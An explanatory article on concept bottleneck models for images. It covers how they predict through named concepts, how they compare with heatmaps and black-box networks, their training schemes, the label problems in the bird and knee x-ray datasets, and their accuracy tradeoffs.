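# Concept bottleneck models and the explanation of predictions from images

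## What is a concept bottleneck model, and what problem does it answer?

A concept bottleneck model is a machine-learning model that makes predictions in two steps. It first estimates a set of concepts, which are properties of the input that a person can name and check, such as "bone spur" in an x-ray or "black wing" in a photograph of a bird. It then computes the prediction from those estimates alone. Researchers build such models so that people can see what a prediction is based on, in terms they already use. Most of the work so far concerns images.

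*Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020), the paper that gave the models their name, starts with the example of a radiologist working with a model that grades knee arthritis. The radiologist wants to know whether the model found a bone spur in an x-ray, and whether it would still have predicted severe arthritis if it hadn't found one.

Most image models offer no way to answer either question. They are black-box models, networks trained straight from input to target (here from x-ray to grade) with no named step in between. Such a network computes many numbers on the way to its grade, but training adjusts them only to make the grade more accurate, so nothing ties any one of them to bone spurs. The network may well use bone spurs, with the evidence spread over hundreds of numbers that also respond to other things. So the radiologist can't read off a number for bone spurs,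 or change it to see how the grade would change.

### What a heatmap shows and what it leaves out

The common way to explain a black-box model for images is a heatmap, which colours each pixel by its importance for the output. Some methods calculate this importance by tracing the output backwards through the layers of the network, and others by covering parts of the image and recording how much the output changes. On a knee x-ray, a heatmap might highlight the edge of the joint. The radiologist would then know where the important pixels are, but not whether the network had responded to a bone spur there, a narrow gap between the bones, or both.

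*From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues, 2022) describes such a case. A network classified a photograph as a northern flicker, a kind of woodpecker, and the heatmap marked the head, above all the black eye and a red stripe. The heatmap doesn't show whether the stripe's colour or its shape mattered, or how much the head counted compared with the feathers. Heatmaps for other bird species almost always mark the head or upper body too. When the researchers split the heatmap up by the network's internal features, the most relevant one was a dotted texture, which they located mainly on the bird's torso. Someone who concluded from the first heatmap that the network relied on the head would have missed this texture.

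Experiments with people suggest that this is also a practical problem. In *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) used pictures with a caption written into them, so that a network could rely on the image or the caption. They measured approximately which one the network relied on, then asked fifty people recruited online to judge this from heatmaps. The participants were right 52% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

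Achtibat and colleagues got a somewhat better but uneven result for heatmaps. They trained two classifiers, one of which learned to use a thick black border around the picture, and asked people whether the border affected the prediction. This should be an easy case for a heatmap, because the border has a fixed position. With Grad-CAM, a widely used heatmap method, people recognised the border's influence in 74.9% of the cases where it had one, but correctly ruled it out in only 52.6% of the cases where it had none. With another method, Integrated Gradients, both figures were close to chance, yet this group reported the highest confidence. The researchers' own method, which adds example images to show what each internal feature responds to, reached 89.1% and 72.6%, although participants rated it the least clear.

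### Predicting through concepts

A concept bottleneck model puts the names inside the model. Write *x* for the input image and suppose that there are *k* concepts. The concept predictor, *g*, maps the image to *k* concept scores, one number for each concept, often between 0 for absent and 1 for present. The final predictor, *f*, maps those scores to the prediction. The whole model is

ŷ = *f*(*g*(*x*)),

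where ŷ is the predicted target: a grade, a species, a type of room. The concept predictor is usually a deep network. The final predictor is usually something much simpler, often a weighted sum, in which case each concept's contribution to the result is its score times its weight. (Notation varies. Knab, Steinmann and colleagues (2026), in *What’s in the Bottle?*, a survey of the field, split the first part in two and keep the letter *g* for the stage before the concept scores.)

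The word "bottleneck" means that *f* receives only the concept scores and has no other access to the image. Other networks can predict both a grade and a list of findings from the same x-ray. The list may be accurate, but the grade does not depend on it, so changing "bone spur" from present to absent leaves the grade the same. In a concept bottleneck model, the radiologist can read the score for "bone spur", set it to zero and recompute the grade, which is called an intervention.

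Changing a concept score shows what would happen to the model's prediction, not to the patient's knee. Koh and colleagues give the example of swelling, which might accompany arthritis without causing it. A swelling score could help a model grade arthritis, and setting that score to zero would lower the grade, but reducing the swelling in the patient's leg would not improve the arthritis.

The two-part form also helps locate errors. In an illustration by Knab and colleagues, a model misclassifies a living room as a bedroom. It gives "bed" a score of 0.8 although the room has no bed, so the error is in the concept predictor. If all the concept scores had been right, the error would have been in the final predictor.

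A concept bottleneck model has two kinds of accuracy. Concept accuracy is how well the concept scores match the true concepts, and task accuracy is how well the final prediction matches the true target. A model can do well on one and badly on the other. If the concepts leave out something in the image that the task needs, even perfect concept scores will not give the right target. A model may also predict the target well from scores that do not track the properties they are named after. The explanation is then of little use, because a score labelled "bone spur", for example, does not measure bone spurs. High concept accuracy on test images is good evidence that the scores track the named properties, but it is not proof. Koh and colleagues point out that the test images may share accidental regularities with the training images, and a concept predictor that relies on those will still score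 well.

Even when both accuracies are high, an ordinary concept bottleneck model gives no reason for its "bone spur" score, because the concept predictor is itself a deep network. It also doesn't show where in the image the spur is, since each concept gets one score for the whole picture. *ConEx* (Elisha, Barkan and colleagues, 2026) describes heatmaps as having the opposite gap, because they show where the relevant part of the image is but not which concept it contains. Some later models try to supply both. *Show and Tell* (Benou and Riklin Raviv, 2025), for instance, computes each concept's score at every point of a coarse grid over the image, which yields a separate heatmap for each concept.

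### Explanation by design and explanation afterwards

A heatmap is a post-hoc explanation, computed after a model has been trained without regard to explanation. A concept bottleneck model is explainable by design, because it computes its prediction from the same scores that a person reads.

Post-hoc explanations can use concepts too. Kim and colleagues' method uses example images of a concept, such as stripes, to find a direction in the network's internal numbers that separates those images from others. It can then measure how sensitive a prediction is to movement along that direction. *Visual-TCAV* (De Santis and colleagues, 2024) builds on this idea and describes a network that mistook an ox for a dalmatian. The concept "spotted" accounted for more than half of the network's raw score for "dalmatian", which explains the mistake in a way that a coloured patch over the animal could not.

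Achtibat and colleagues argue against building concepts into the model, because models that are explainable by design need special architectures, data and labels, or special training, while a post-hoc method works on the ordinary networks that people already use. The argument for building them in is that a black-box model may never have learned the concepts one wants to ask about. Koh and colleagues tested this by training linear probes, simple readouts that try to recover each concept from the internal numbers of a finished black-box model. On knee x-rays, the best probe's average error was 0.68, compared with 0.53 for a bottleneck model, in units of each concept's standard deviation. On bird photographs, the probes got about 9% of the concepts wrong and the bottleneck models about 3%. A more flexible readout might have recovered more, so these results do not prove that the information was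 missing. But even when a probe finds "bone spur" among the internal numbers, it is unclear how to alter those numbers to change only that concept, and the radiologist's second question cannot be answered without doing so. Better probes would not solve this problem.

### Attribute models before 2020

The idea predates the term "concept bottleneck model". In *Attribute and Simile Classifiers for Face Verification*, Kumar, Berg and colleagues (2009) built a system to decide whether two photographs show the same person. They trained 65 classifiers for describable attributes such as "eyeglasses", "round jaw" or "gray hair", each on at least 1,000 labelled examples. The classifiers' accuracy ranged from 64% for "wavy hair" to over 95% for "smiling". A final classifier compared the two photographs' attribute scores, but it also received a few technical measurements, such as the angle of the head,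 so the bottleneck was not quite strict. On Labeled Faces in the Wild, a standard benchmark of 6,000 pairs, the system was right 83.62% of the time, which beat every earlier method. Kumar and colleagues also thought that many cues to identity have no concise description in words, so they added classifiers for likeness to the eyes, nose or mouth of particular reference people. Accuracy rose to 85.29%. People reached 99.20% when ten judgements were averaged for each pair.

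In the same year, Lampert, Nickisch and Harmeling (2009) used attributes differently in *Learning to detect unseen object classes by between-class attribute transfer*. They assembled more than 30,000 images of 50 kinds of animal, described by 85 attributes. Their system learned to recognise the attributes in images of some animals and could then identify animals absent from its training images, given only a list of each one's attributes.

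Networks trained without named attributes soon overtook this approach. *DeepFace* (Taigman, Yang and colleagues, 2014) reached 97.35% on the same face benchmark with a network that worked on the pixels of aligned faces. A year later, *FaceNet* (Schroff, Kalenichenko and Philbin, 2015) reached 99.63%, above the human figure, with a network that turns each face into 128 unnamed numbers. Taigman and colleagues attribute the general trend to the growth of data, because with enough of it a network can learn features that suit the task better than those an engineer can design. DeepFace's network learned from four million photographs, and FaceNet's from at least a hundred million. The jump from 85% to over 99% therefore reflects far more data and much larger networks as well as the removal of the names, so it cannot show how much the names alone had lowered accuracy. It still left the impression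 that one had to choose between accuracy and concepts. Attribute models survived mainly in settings like Lampert's, where training images are scarce.

Koh and colleagues revisited the old design with a modern network. They resize one layer of an ordinary deep network so that it has one unit per concept, then train those units to match concept labels. The model needs these labels only during training. On both of their tasks, they found accuracy comparable to that of black-box models.

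After that, the field grew slowly at first and then quickly. Of the more than 100 papers that Knab and colleagues surveyed, two date from 2020, eleven from 2023 and fifty from 2025. More than 80% of the papers cover only images. The rest extend to text, tables, video and measurements over time.

### Two datasets that recur

Koh and colleagues tested their models on knee x-rays and photographs of birds. Much of the later evidence also comes from one of these two kinds of image, especially the birds. They differ in ways that affect how to interpret the results.

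The x-rays come from the Osteoarthritis Initiative, a study that followed people who had knee arthritis or a high risk of it. The dataset holds 36,369 data points from 4,172 patients, each representing one knee at one visit. The target is the Kellgren-Lawrence grade, the standard measure of severity, which radiologists assign on a scale from 0 to 4. Koh and colleagues merged grades 0 and 1, leaving four levels. They had to do this because radiologists had assessed most of the concepts only in people with at least grade 2 in some knee at some visit. The researchers set the missing concepts to zero for everyone else, so the concepts could not distinguish grade 0 from grade 1. They kept 10 of 18 clinical concepts: bone spurs and hardened bone, each at four places in the joint, and narrowing of the joint space on the inner and outer sides. They dropped the other eight, including cysts, because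 at least 95% of the training x-rays did not show them.

The bird dataset, Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011 (CUB), has 11,788 photographs of 200 species, and the task is to name the species. It originally came with 312 yes-or-no attributes for colours, shapes and patterns. A single online worker with no special knowledge of birds supplied each label, and workers used different words for similar colours, such as "red" and "rufous" for a belly. Koh and colleagues therefore took a majority vote within each species. If more than half of the crows are labelled as having black wings, every crow is given that label. They then kept only the 112 attributes that occur in at least ten species.

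The vote removes noise, but it also gives all birds of a species the same concept labels, even if one is a brown female and another a bright male, or if a branch hides the wing. In the knee data, concepts can differ between knees with the same grade. Because the bird labels describe the species rather than the individual photograph, a model can score well on "wing is black" by recognising the species first.

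### Images taken from above

Knab and colleagues also list a model that estimates the mass of vegetation from satellite images. Such work uses overhead images, which are taken from an aircraft, drone or satellite looking down. An image's ground sampling distance is the width of ground that one pixel covers, and it largely determines which concepts anyone could check in the image. A car 4.5 metres long spans fifteen pixels at 0.3 metres but less than half a pixel at 10 metres, where a small house takes up about one pixel. Optical sensors record reflected sunlight, often including infrared light that the eye cannot see, so they need daylight and a clear sky. Radar sends out microwaves and records the echo. It works at night and through cloud, and its signal depends more on the surface's roughness, moisture and structure than on its colour. Lidar sends down pulses of laser light and times their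 return to measure distance. Over a forest, the difference between the distances to the treetops and to the ground is the height of the canopy.

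## How does the model learn to go from image to concepts to prediction?

In Koh and colleagues' resized layer, each of the *k* units (the numbers that the layer produces) stands for one concept. An extra term in the loss, the measure of error that training reduces step by step, ties each unit to its concept by comparing the unit with the labels for that concept. The layers up to and including the resized one form the concept predictor *g*, and the layers after it form the final predictor *f*.

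A resized layer also needs a concept loss for its units to represent the concepts. The black-box model that Koh and colleagues use for comparison has a layer of *k* units too, but it is trained without a concept loss, so its units take whatever values help predict the target.

Each training example is a triple (*x*, *c*, *y*) of an image, a list of its *k* concept labels, and its target. For the knees, a triple holds an x-ray, its ten concept readings and a grade. These readings are numbers on a scale, so the researchers use squared error as the loss. The bird concepts are yes-or-no, so for those the researchers use cross-entropy, which is small when the model gives the right answer a high probability and grows without limit as that probability approaches zero. A typical bird concept is absent about nine times as often as it is present, and a model could do well by always answering "absent",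 so the researchers give the "present" labels more weight.

### An invented example

Suppose a model decides whether an overhead image shows a highway, and its final predictor is a weighted sum. The numbers in this example are invented.

| | Concept score | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lane markings | 0.9 | 3 | +2.7 |
| On-ramps | 0.7 | 2 | +1.4 |
| Vegetation | 0.2 | −4 | −0.8 |
| Intercept | | | −1.0 |
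| Sum | | | 2.3 |

The intercept is a constant that the model learns along with the weights. The sigmoid function turns the sum into a probability of 1 / (1 + e^(−2.3)) ≈ 0.91, so the model gives the image a 91% chance of showing a highway.

The last column is the explanation. Lane markings contributed most to this answer, on-ramps helped, and a little vegetation counted slightly against it. Vegetation has the largest weight, but it mattered least here because its score is low. With a vegetation score of 0.9, the sum would be −0.5 and the probability about 0.38. Explaining the answer for one image therefore requires the contributions, which combine the model's fixed weights with that image's scores.

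When there are more than two possible answers, each has its own set of weights, and the model chooses the answer with the highest sum. For 200 bird species and 112 concepts, that makes 22,400 weights. A person can still look up why the model labeled one photograph a crow, but the whole table is too long to read in practice.

### Three ways to train the two parts

Koh and colleagues compare three training schemes. L_C is the loss on one concept, and L_Y is the loss on the target. Each formula below is summed over all training images, where g_j(x) is the score for concept *j* and c_j is its label.

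Independent training treats the two parts as separate problems. The concept predictor learns to match the concept labels, and the final predictor learns to get from the true labels to the target:

*g* minimises Σ_j L_C(g_j(x), c_j), and *f* minimises L_Y(f(c), y).

Sequential training fits *g* in the same way and then freezes it. The final predictor learns from the scores that the finished *g* gives to the training images:

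*f* minimises L_Y(f(g(x)), y), with *g* fixed.

Joint training fits both parts at once by minimising a combined loss:

L_Y(f(g(x)), y) + λ · Σ_j L_C(g_j(x), c_j).

The researchers choose a number, λ, that sets how much errors on the concepts count compared with errors on the target. The concept scores affect both kinds of error, so a wrong grade now changes the concept predictor too. Training may move the "bone spur" score away from its label if that reduces the error in the grade by enough.

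| Scheme | What *g* learns from | What *f* receives in training | What *f* receives at test time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | Concept labels | True concept labels | Scores from *g* |
| Sequential | Concept labels | Scores from the finished *g* | Scores from *g* |
| Joint | Concept labels and targets | Scores from *g* while *g* is still changing | Scores from *g* |

Independent and sequential training produce the same concept predictor, *g*, and differ only in *f*. In independent training on the birds, *f* is trained only on zeros and ones, but at test time it may receive 0.6 for "black wing". Zhang, Barry and Brandao (2025), in *Uncertainty-Aware Concept Bottleneck Models with Enhanced Interpretability*, name this mismatch as a weakness of independent training. An independently trained *f* also cannot adapt to the errors of *g*, whereas sequential training can give less weight to a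 concept that *g* often gets wrong. Sequential training mostly avoids the mismatch. Zhang and colleagues consider it free of the problem, but *g* will usually be more accurate on its own training images than on new ones, so *f* still learns from somewhat better scores than it will later receive. Independent training has an advantage when a person replaces a score with the true value, because *f* then gets the kind of input it learned from.

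In joint training, the concept labels lose their influence as λ approaches 0, and the result is an ordinary black-box model with a layer of *k* unnamed units. As λ grows towards infinity, the target loses its influence on *g*, so *g* fits only the concept labels and *f* adapts to its scores, as in sequential training. Koh and colleagues chose the λ that gave the highest task accuracy while keeping concept accuracy high on images held out for this purpose, which was 1 for the knees and 0.01 for the birds. When they tried 0.01 on the knees, the concept scores matched the true concepts less well. The effect of a given λ depends on the losses, the number of concepts and the data.

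Training the parts separately also lets them learn from different amounts of data. Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026), in *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, built a model that tells two species of sparrow apart by six concepts, such as "striped chest" and "white throat". They left a deep network unchanged and trained one simple classifier per concept on its output, using 28,470 concept labels in all. The final predictor was trained on only 51 birds, and the whole model identified the species correctly in 81.4% of the test images. In principle, an independently trained *f* could learn from a table of species and their concepts, without any images.

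Some models combine the schemes. *What Truly Grounds a Concept?* (2026) describes a model that is first trained jointly. Its designers then freeze the concept predictor *g* and refit the final predictor *f*. Refitting adapts *f* to the scores that the frozen *g* produces, but it does not undo any influence that the target had on *g* during joint training.

According to Knab and colleagues, joint and sequential training are both common and no scheme dominates. Independent training needs true concept labels for both *f* and *g*, so many of the models that do without such labels can't use it. The choice sometimes makes little difference. *Explainable Visual Anomaly Detection via Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) compares the three schemes on MVTec AD, which contains photographs of industrial products with and without defects. Joint training did about as well as independent training and was slightly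 better at identifying defective images, so the researchers used it.

### Probabilities, logits or yes/no values

For a yes-or-no concept, the resized layer first produces a logit, which can be any positive or negative number or zero. The sigmoid function then turns the logit into a probability. A logit of 0 becomes 0.5, 4 becomes 0.98 and 8 becomes 0.9997. Whoever builds the model has to decide whether to pass the logit or the probability to *f*.

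In the highway example, *f* received probabilities. The corresponding logits are about 2.2 for lane markings, 0.85 for on-ramps and −1.4 for vegetation. Training *f* on these logits instead would produce different weights, but a negative weight on vegetation would now multiply a negative number and contribute a positive amount. The explanation would then show the lack of vegetation as evidence for a highway, rather than showing a small deduction for possible vegetation.

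In their sequential and joint models for the birds, Koh and colleagues pass the concept logits to the part that predicts the species. When they trained a joint model on probabilities instead, its species classification error rose from 19.9% to 22.4%. They suspect that the sigmoid makes training harder. Because it flattens out at both ends, a large change in a logit may barely change the probability, which leaves little signal for adjusting the logit during training.

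Probabilities are easier for a person to use than logits, because 0 means absent and 1 means present, while a logit has no such fixed values. To mark a concept as present, Koh and colleagues had to set its logit to the 95th percentile of the values seen in training, and to mark it as absent, they used the 5th. They call this choice arbitrary. *Interactive Concept Bottleneck Models* (Chauhan, Tiwari and colleagues, 2022) describes a system that asks people for the true values of selected concepts, and its joint model passes probabilities to *f*.

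A stricter option is to pass on only a yes or no for each concept. Researchers call such a model "hard" and one that passes on probabilities "soft". The simplest way to get a yes or no is to round each probability at 0.5. The highway image then counts as having lane markings and on-ramps but no vegetation, and the calculation no longer includes the doubt about the on-ramps. The sum is 3 + 2 − 1 = 4, and the probability of a highway rises to 0.98.

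Another method preserves the uncertainty about the concepts by computing the prediction for every combination of yes and no, then averaging the results according to how probable each combination is. If the three concepts are treated as independent, the eight combinations give an average of about 0.80. This is lower than the 0.91 from using the probabilities directly, because the combinations without lane markings or with vegetation lower the average more than the favourable ones can raise it. With 112 concepts there are more than 10^33 combinations, so researchers draw a few at random. Shin, Jo and colleagues (2023) draw five in *A Closer Look at the Intervention Procedure of Concept Bottleneck Models*.

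The main reason to use yes/no values is to limit leakage, the extra information that a finely graded score can carry. They also discard legitimate information about how clearly a concept shows. Park (2026), in *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models*, found only a small cost in accuracy. On the birds, the soft model named the right species 67.5% of the time and the hard model 67.3%. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 categories, the figures were 39.3% and 38.0%. (Accuracies on the birds differ between studies, which use different networks and settings, so these figures are best compared within one study.)

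A score near zero is ambiguous, whatever its form. Knab and colleagues point out that it can mean the concept is definitely absent, that there is little evidence for it, or that the image doesn't allow a judgement. A vegetation score of 0.2 might come from bare concrete or from a blurred picture, and most models can't record which.

### Labels for each image or for each class

All three schemes depend on the concept labels. In the knee data, each x-ray has its own labels. Two radiologists read the joint space, with a procedure for settling some disagreements, and one radiologist read each of the other concepts. The bird labels come from a majority vote within each species.

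*Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* (Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues, 2026) compares the species labels produced by the vote with the original labels for every pair of photograph and concept. The two agree in only about 82% of cases. Agreement is still only about 84% among the labels that workers had marked as definite, so hesitant workers are not the main cause of the disagreement. It comes partly from hidden body parts and differences between birds of one species, and partly from errors in the original labels, such as labels for the body and tail on a photograph that shows only the head.

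The species labels are much easier to learn. Saralajew and colleagues trained the same kind of joint model on each set of labels. With labels for each photograph, it reached a concept accuracy of 80.2% and identified the right species 58.2% of the time. With labels for each species, the figures were 94.8% and 72.6%. The higher concept accuracy does not mean that the model describes photographs better, because each model was scored against the kind of labels it was trained on. They argue the opposite, since a model that followed the evidence in each photograph would match the species labels only about 82% of the time, and anything far above that must come from recognising the species first. The 82% limit is not exact, because some of the disagreement between the two sets of labels comes from workers' mistakes, and a model without those mistakes could match the species labels more often. It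 would still differ from them wherever a wing is hidden or the plumage is unusual.

The vote also makes *f*'s task easier. It gives each species a fixed list of concepts, so the species can be looked up from a correct list. Predicting the species from the original labels is hard. When Saralajew and colleagues gave classifiers the workers' labels for each photograph but not the image, the best classifier identified the right species 37.5% of the time.

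Shin and colleagues give the example of black terns, most of which have black underparts in the dataset's photographs, though some have white ones. After the vote, every black tern has the label "black underparts". For a tern with white underparts, the model tends to name the right species when it wrongly scores the underparts as black, and may name the wrong species when it correctly scores them as white. Shin and colleagues worry about the same effect in data about people, where a vote within an occupation could overwrite the race or gender label of anyone in the minority.

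Labeling concepts for each class is a reasonable way to remove noise when the members of a class look alike, and it takes far less work than labeling each image, since one list covers every image in the class. But these labels are a poor basis for claims about what a model has detected in a particular image.

### Other kinds of score

Most concept bottleneck models in the survey by Knab and colleagues use graded scores, which are easy to train and can express degrees. Yes/no scores work well with explicit rules but are harder to train and can be too rigid for a concept such as "bright". A smaller group predicts a probability distribution instead of a single value, which represents uncertainty better but takes more computation.

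One use of a distribution is to record which concepts go together. An ordinary concept bottleneck model treats the concepts as separate once it has the image, although a bird with a black crown usually has a black throat as well. Park's model assumes a number of hidden classes, each of which stands for a typical combination of concepts. For an image *x*, it computes the probability π_k(x) of each hidden class *k*, and the probability p_kj(x) of each concept *j* within that class. The overall probability of concept *j* is then

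Σ_k π_k(x) · p_kj(x).

If a person tells the model that the crown is black, hidden classes in which black crowns are common become more probable, which raises the score for "black throat". On the birds, this model reached 96.1% concept accuracy and 72.4% task accuracy, compared with 95.2% and 67.5% for the ordinary soft model. Some of that gain may come from the species labels, because when all birds of a species share one list of concepts, a hidden class can amount to a species. On CIFAR-10, which has ten categories of photograph, task accuracy rose less, from 69.6% to 71.5%.

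### Other final predictors

According to Knab and colleagues, the most common final predictor by far is a weighted sum of the concepts. A weighted sum cannot express every relation between concepts. For example, it cannot represent the rule "exactly one of these two concepts is present", because each concept pushes the result in the same direction whether or not the other is present.

A small network can represent such rules, but the explanation is harder to read. Koh and colleagues use a weighted sum for the birds and a three-layer network for the knees. When they replaced the knee network with a weighted sum, accuracy stayed about the same, but correcting concept scores by hand improved the predictions less than it had with the network, and they could not explain why.

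Other designs try to keep the explanation readable in a different form. Zhang and colleagues give each class a template that says which concepts should be present. The model picks the class whose template is closest to the image's concept scores, where the distance is the sum of the differences for each concept. In their illustration, a template of 1, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 0 and scores of 0.7, 0.9, 0.1, 1, 0, 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2 give a distance of 1.4. The seventh concept, which should have been absent, adds the most, 0.5. An image that is far from every template probably belongs to none of the classes, so the distance can also be used to detect such images.

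A decision tree applies a series of tests to the concepts, and the result of each test determines the next. In *Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models*, Ragkousis and Parbhoo (2024) first train a tree on the true yes/no concept labels. Where a branch mixes several classes, they add tests on the concept probabilities, such as whether a score exceeds a threshold. A reader can then see which predictions depend on whether a concept is present and which depend on the concept predictor's confidence.

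Logic rules work in a similar way, with statements such as "lane markings and on-ramps, but no vegetation". Knab and colleagues also list models that pass the concepts to a large language model, which reasons about them in text, and models that arrange the concepts in a graph and process it with a network designed for graphs. Users can discuss the answer with a language model, but it is itself a large black box, so the reasons it gives may not be what produced the prediction.

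## Does passing through concepts cost accuracy?

This question can mean two things. One is whether a concept bottleneck model predicts the target less accurately than a black-box model. The other is whether a jointly trained bottleneck model predicts the target less accurately when λ, the weight on concept errors, is set so that the model predicts concepts more accurately. The two answers can differ because a joint model with λ close to 0 is almost a black-box model and should match one in accuracy.

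### Knees and birds against a black-box model

Koh and colleagues compared their three training schemes with three models that have no concept bottleneck. For the knees, task error is the root mean squared error (the square root of the average squared difference) between the predicted and true grades on a scale from 0 to 3. Concept error is the same measure in units of each concept's standard deviation. For the birds, both columns give the percentage of wrong answers.

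| Model | Knees, task error | Knees, concept error | Birds, task error | Birds, concept error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.435 | 0.529 | 24.0% | 3.4% |
| Sequential | 0.418 | 0.527 | 24.3% | 3.4% |
| Joint | 0.418 | 0.543 | 19.9% | 3.1% |
| Black box | 0.441 | – | 17.5% | – |
| Black box without the narrow layer | 0.443 | – | 17.3% | – |
| Black box that also learns the concepts | 0.425 | – | 16.2% | – |

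On the x-rays, the bottleneck did not reduce accuracy. The joint and sequential models had about 5% less error than the black-box model, and the independent model's result varied too much between training runs to distinguish it from the black-box model's. On the birds, every bottleneck model did worse than the black-box model. The joint model named the wrong species in 2.4 more photographs per hundred, and the sequential model in 6.8 more.

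The last two rows help explain these differences. The ordinary black-box model has the same narrow layer as the bottleneck models, and removing that layer barely changed the results. So the narrowness doesn't account for the lost accuracy on the birds.

The model in the last row learns to predict the concepts as a side task, but its prediction of the target doesn't pass through them. It is trained on the same concept labels as the bottleneck models, while the ordinary black-box model is trained without them. On the knees, the difference between its error of 0.425 and the joint model's 0.418 is small enough to be chance. Much of the bottleneck models' advantage there may therefore come from the extra labels, which a model can also use without a bottleneck. On the birds, the extra labels lower the black-box model's error, which increases the joint model's disadvantage from 2.4 to 3.7 points.

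### Task accuracy against concept accuracy

To study the effect of λ, Koh and colleagues plotted each model's task error against its concept error and marked the frontier, the best combinations of the two that any model reached. On the knee data, a model could do well on both at once, with little tradeoff. On the bird data, the black-box models and the joint models with a small λ had the lowest task errors, so making the concepts accurate reduced task accuracy somewhat.

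Even so, the joint model in the table has lower error than the sequential one on the bird data, both in predicting concepts and in predicting species. This is because the concept labels are assigned by species, so the two goals partly overlap.

Concept accuracy and species accuracy conflict more sharply when none of the network's features covers the whole bird. Saralajew and colleagues used a network whose features each depend on a patch of only 33 by 33 pixels. They trained one version on the concept labels alone and another on concepts and species jointly. After training, they fitted a weighted sum of each version's concept scores to measure how well the scores identify the species. Joint training raised species accuracy from 43% to 55% but lowered concept accuracy from 90.4% to 70.6%.

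Part of that drop may come from scores that shifted past the cut-off between "absent" and "present". The chance that an image with the concept scores higher than an image without it doesn't depend on the cut-off. That chance also fell, though by less, from about 83% to 72%. Training the model to name the species had changed what the concept scores measured.

### Fewer x-rays and unfamiliar backgrounds

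Koh and colleagues also compared models retrained on random subsets of the data. On the knee x-rays, a sequential bottleneck model trained on about 25% of the data (roughly 5,300 x-rays instead of 21,340) did as well as the black-box model trained on all of it.

The bottleneck model needs fewer x-rays than the black-box model but more labels. Each x-ray needs ten concept readings as well as a grade, so 5,300 x-rays carry about 58,000 labels, more than twice as many as the black-box model used. The researchers argue that this can still be a good exchange in medicine, where a new example may require an expensive or invasive procedure, while a doctor already looking at the image can add a few readings cheaply. There was no comparable saving on the bird data. The joint and black-box models were more accurate than the other two at every training-set size, and the joint model was slightly more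 accurate than the black-box model when data were scarce.

"Concept Bottleneck Models" also tests what happens when an accidental regularity in the training images disappears. Its TravelingBirds dataset consists of birds cut out of their photographs and pasted onto new backgrounds. In the training images, each species has its own kind of background, so all robins might appear against the sky. In the test images, the backgrounds are shuffled, so robins might appear on grassy plains instead.

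The black-box model got 62.7% of the test images wrong, compared with 48.2% for the joint and independent models and 49.6% for the sequential model. The concept models probably did better because many species share a concept such as "black wing", so the concept appears in front of many backgrounds during training and no single background predicts it. Each species appeared in front of only one kind of place during training, so the background helped identify the species in training but not in the test.

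The bottleneck reduced the damage but did not prevent it. The joint model's task error was still more than twice its error on the ordinary photographs, and its concept error rose from 3.1% to 6.9%, or about eight wrong concepts out of 112 for each bird. Koh and colleagues do not expect an arbitrary set of concepts to make a model more robust, because the result depends on the concepts and on what changes between training and use. If birds with webbed feet had always been photographed in front of water in the training set, for example, the concept predictor could have learned to detect water instead.

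### When the concepts leave something out

A bottleneck can lose accuracy because its concepts do not hold everything that the task needs. A complete concept set meets the condition that Knab and colleagues write as

*y* ⊥ *x* | *c*,

which means that the target *y* is independent of the image *x* once the concepts *c* are known. Someone who already had the true concepts would learn nothing more about the target by looking at the image. The knee concepts come fairly close to this, since radiologists use them to assign the grade. A target such as the liveability of a neighbourhood is a harder case, because no short list of concepts is likely to exhaust it.

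*Hierarchical Concept-Based Interpretable Models* (Hill, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik, 2026) reports a large loss of accuracy in one experiment. Each image contained two handwritten digits from 0 to 6, and the task was to give their sum. The concept bottleneck model had only two concepts: whether the first digit was greater than three, and whether the second was. It gave the right sum for 23% of the images, compared with 94% for a black-box model.

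The bottleneck model could hardly have done better using only what the concepts mean. If both digits are greater than three, the best guess for the sum is 10, which is right in three of the nine possible cases. Making the best guess for every combination of concepts gives the right sum for 13 of the 49 possible pairs of digits. So even perfect concept scores would allow an accuracy of only about 27%, if all digits are equally common.

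Errors in the predicted concepts can also lower accuracy, even when the concept set is complete. The bird labels are complete in the formal sense that a correct list identifies the species, yet the sequential model lost 6.8 points. Its final predictor receives estimates instead of the true labels, and a concept error of 3.4% means about four wrong concepts per photograph. Some species differ in only a few concepts, so these errors can be enough to confuse them.

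The final predictor can also be too simple for the task. For example, a weighted sum cannot express the rule "exactly one of these two concepts is present". Accuracy then suffers even if the concept set is complete, as Debot and Marra (2025) point out in *Quantifying the Accuracy–Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models*.

### When a bottleneck can help

If the concepts are complete, learning them first can make the target easier to predict. Koh and colleagues calculated the benefit for a simple case. The input is *d* numbers drawn from a normal distribution. Each of the *k* concepts is a weighted sum of these numbers plus noise with variance σ_C², and the target is a weighted sum of the concepts plus noise with variance σ_Y².

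They compare two ways of learning to predict the target. The standard model fits one linear regression from input to target. The independent bottleneck model fits one regression from input to concepts and another from concepts to target. No model can predict the noise, so the researchers look at the excess error, which is the mean squared error beyond that of the best possible prediction from the input. As the number of training examples goes to infinity,

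(excess error of the bottleneck model) / (excess error of the standard model) ≤ ((*k*/*d*)σ_Y² + σ_C²) / (σ_Y² + σ_C²).

With 10 concepts, 1,000 input numbers, σ_Y² = 1 and σ_C² = 0.1, *k*/*d* is 0.01 and the bound is (0.01 + 0.1) / (1 + 0.1) = 0.1. The bottleneck model's excess error is therefore at most a tenth of the standard model's.

The standard model estimates 1,000 weights from targets with a total noise variance of 1.1. The bottleneck model estimates 1,000 weights for each concept, but from concept labels with a noise variance of only 0.1. It then estimates just ten more weights to predict the noisier target from the concepts. If the concept labels were as noisy as the target, with σ_C² = 1, the bound would rise to about 0.5.

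With 10,000 training examples, the formulas behind the bound give an excess error of about 0.12 for the standard model and 0.012 for the bottleneck model. The total errors are proportionally much closer, at about 1.22 and 1.11, because both include an unavoidable error of 1.1. As the training data grow, both excess errors shrink towards zero and the bottleneck model's advantage disappears.

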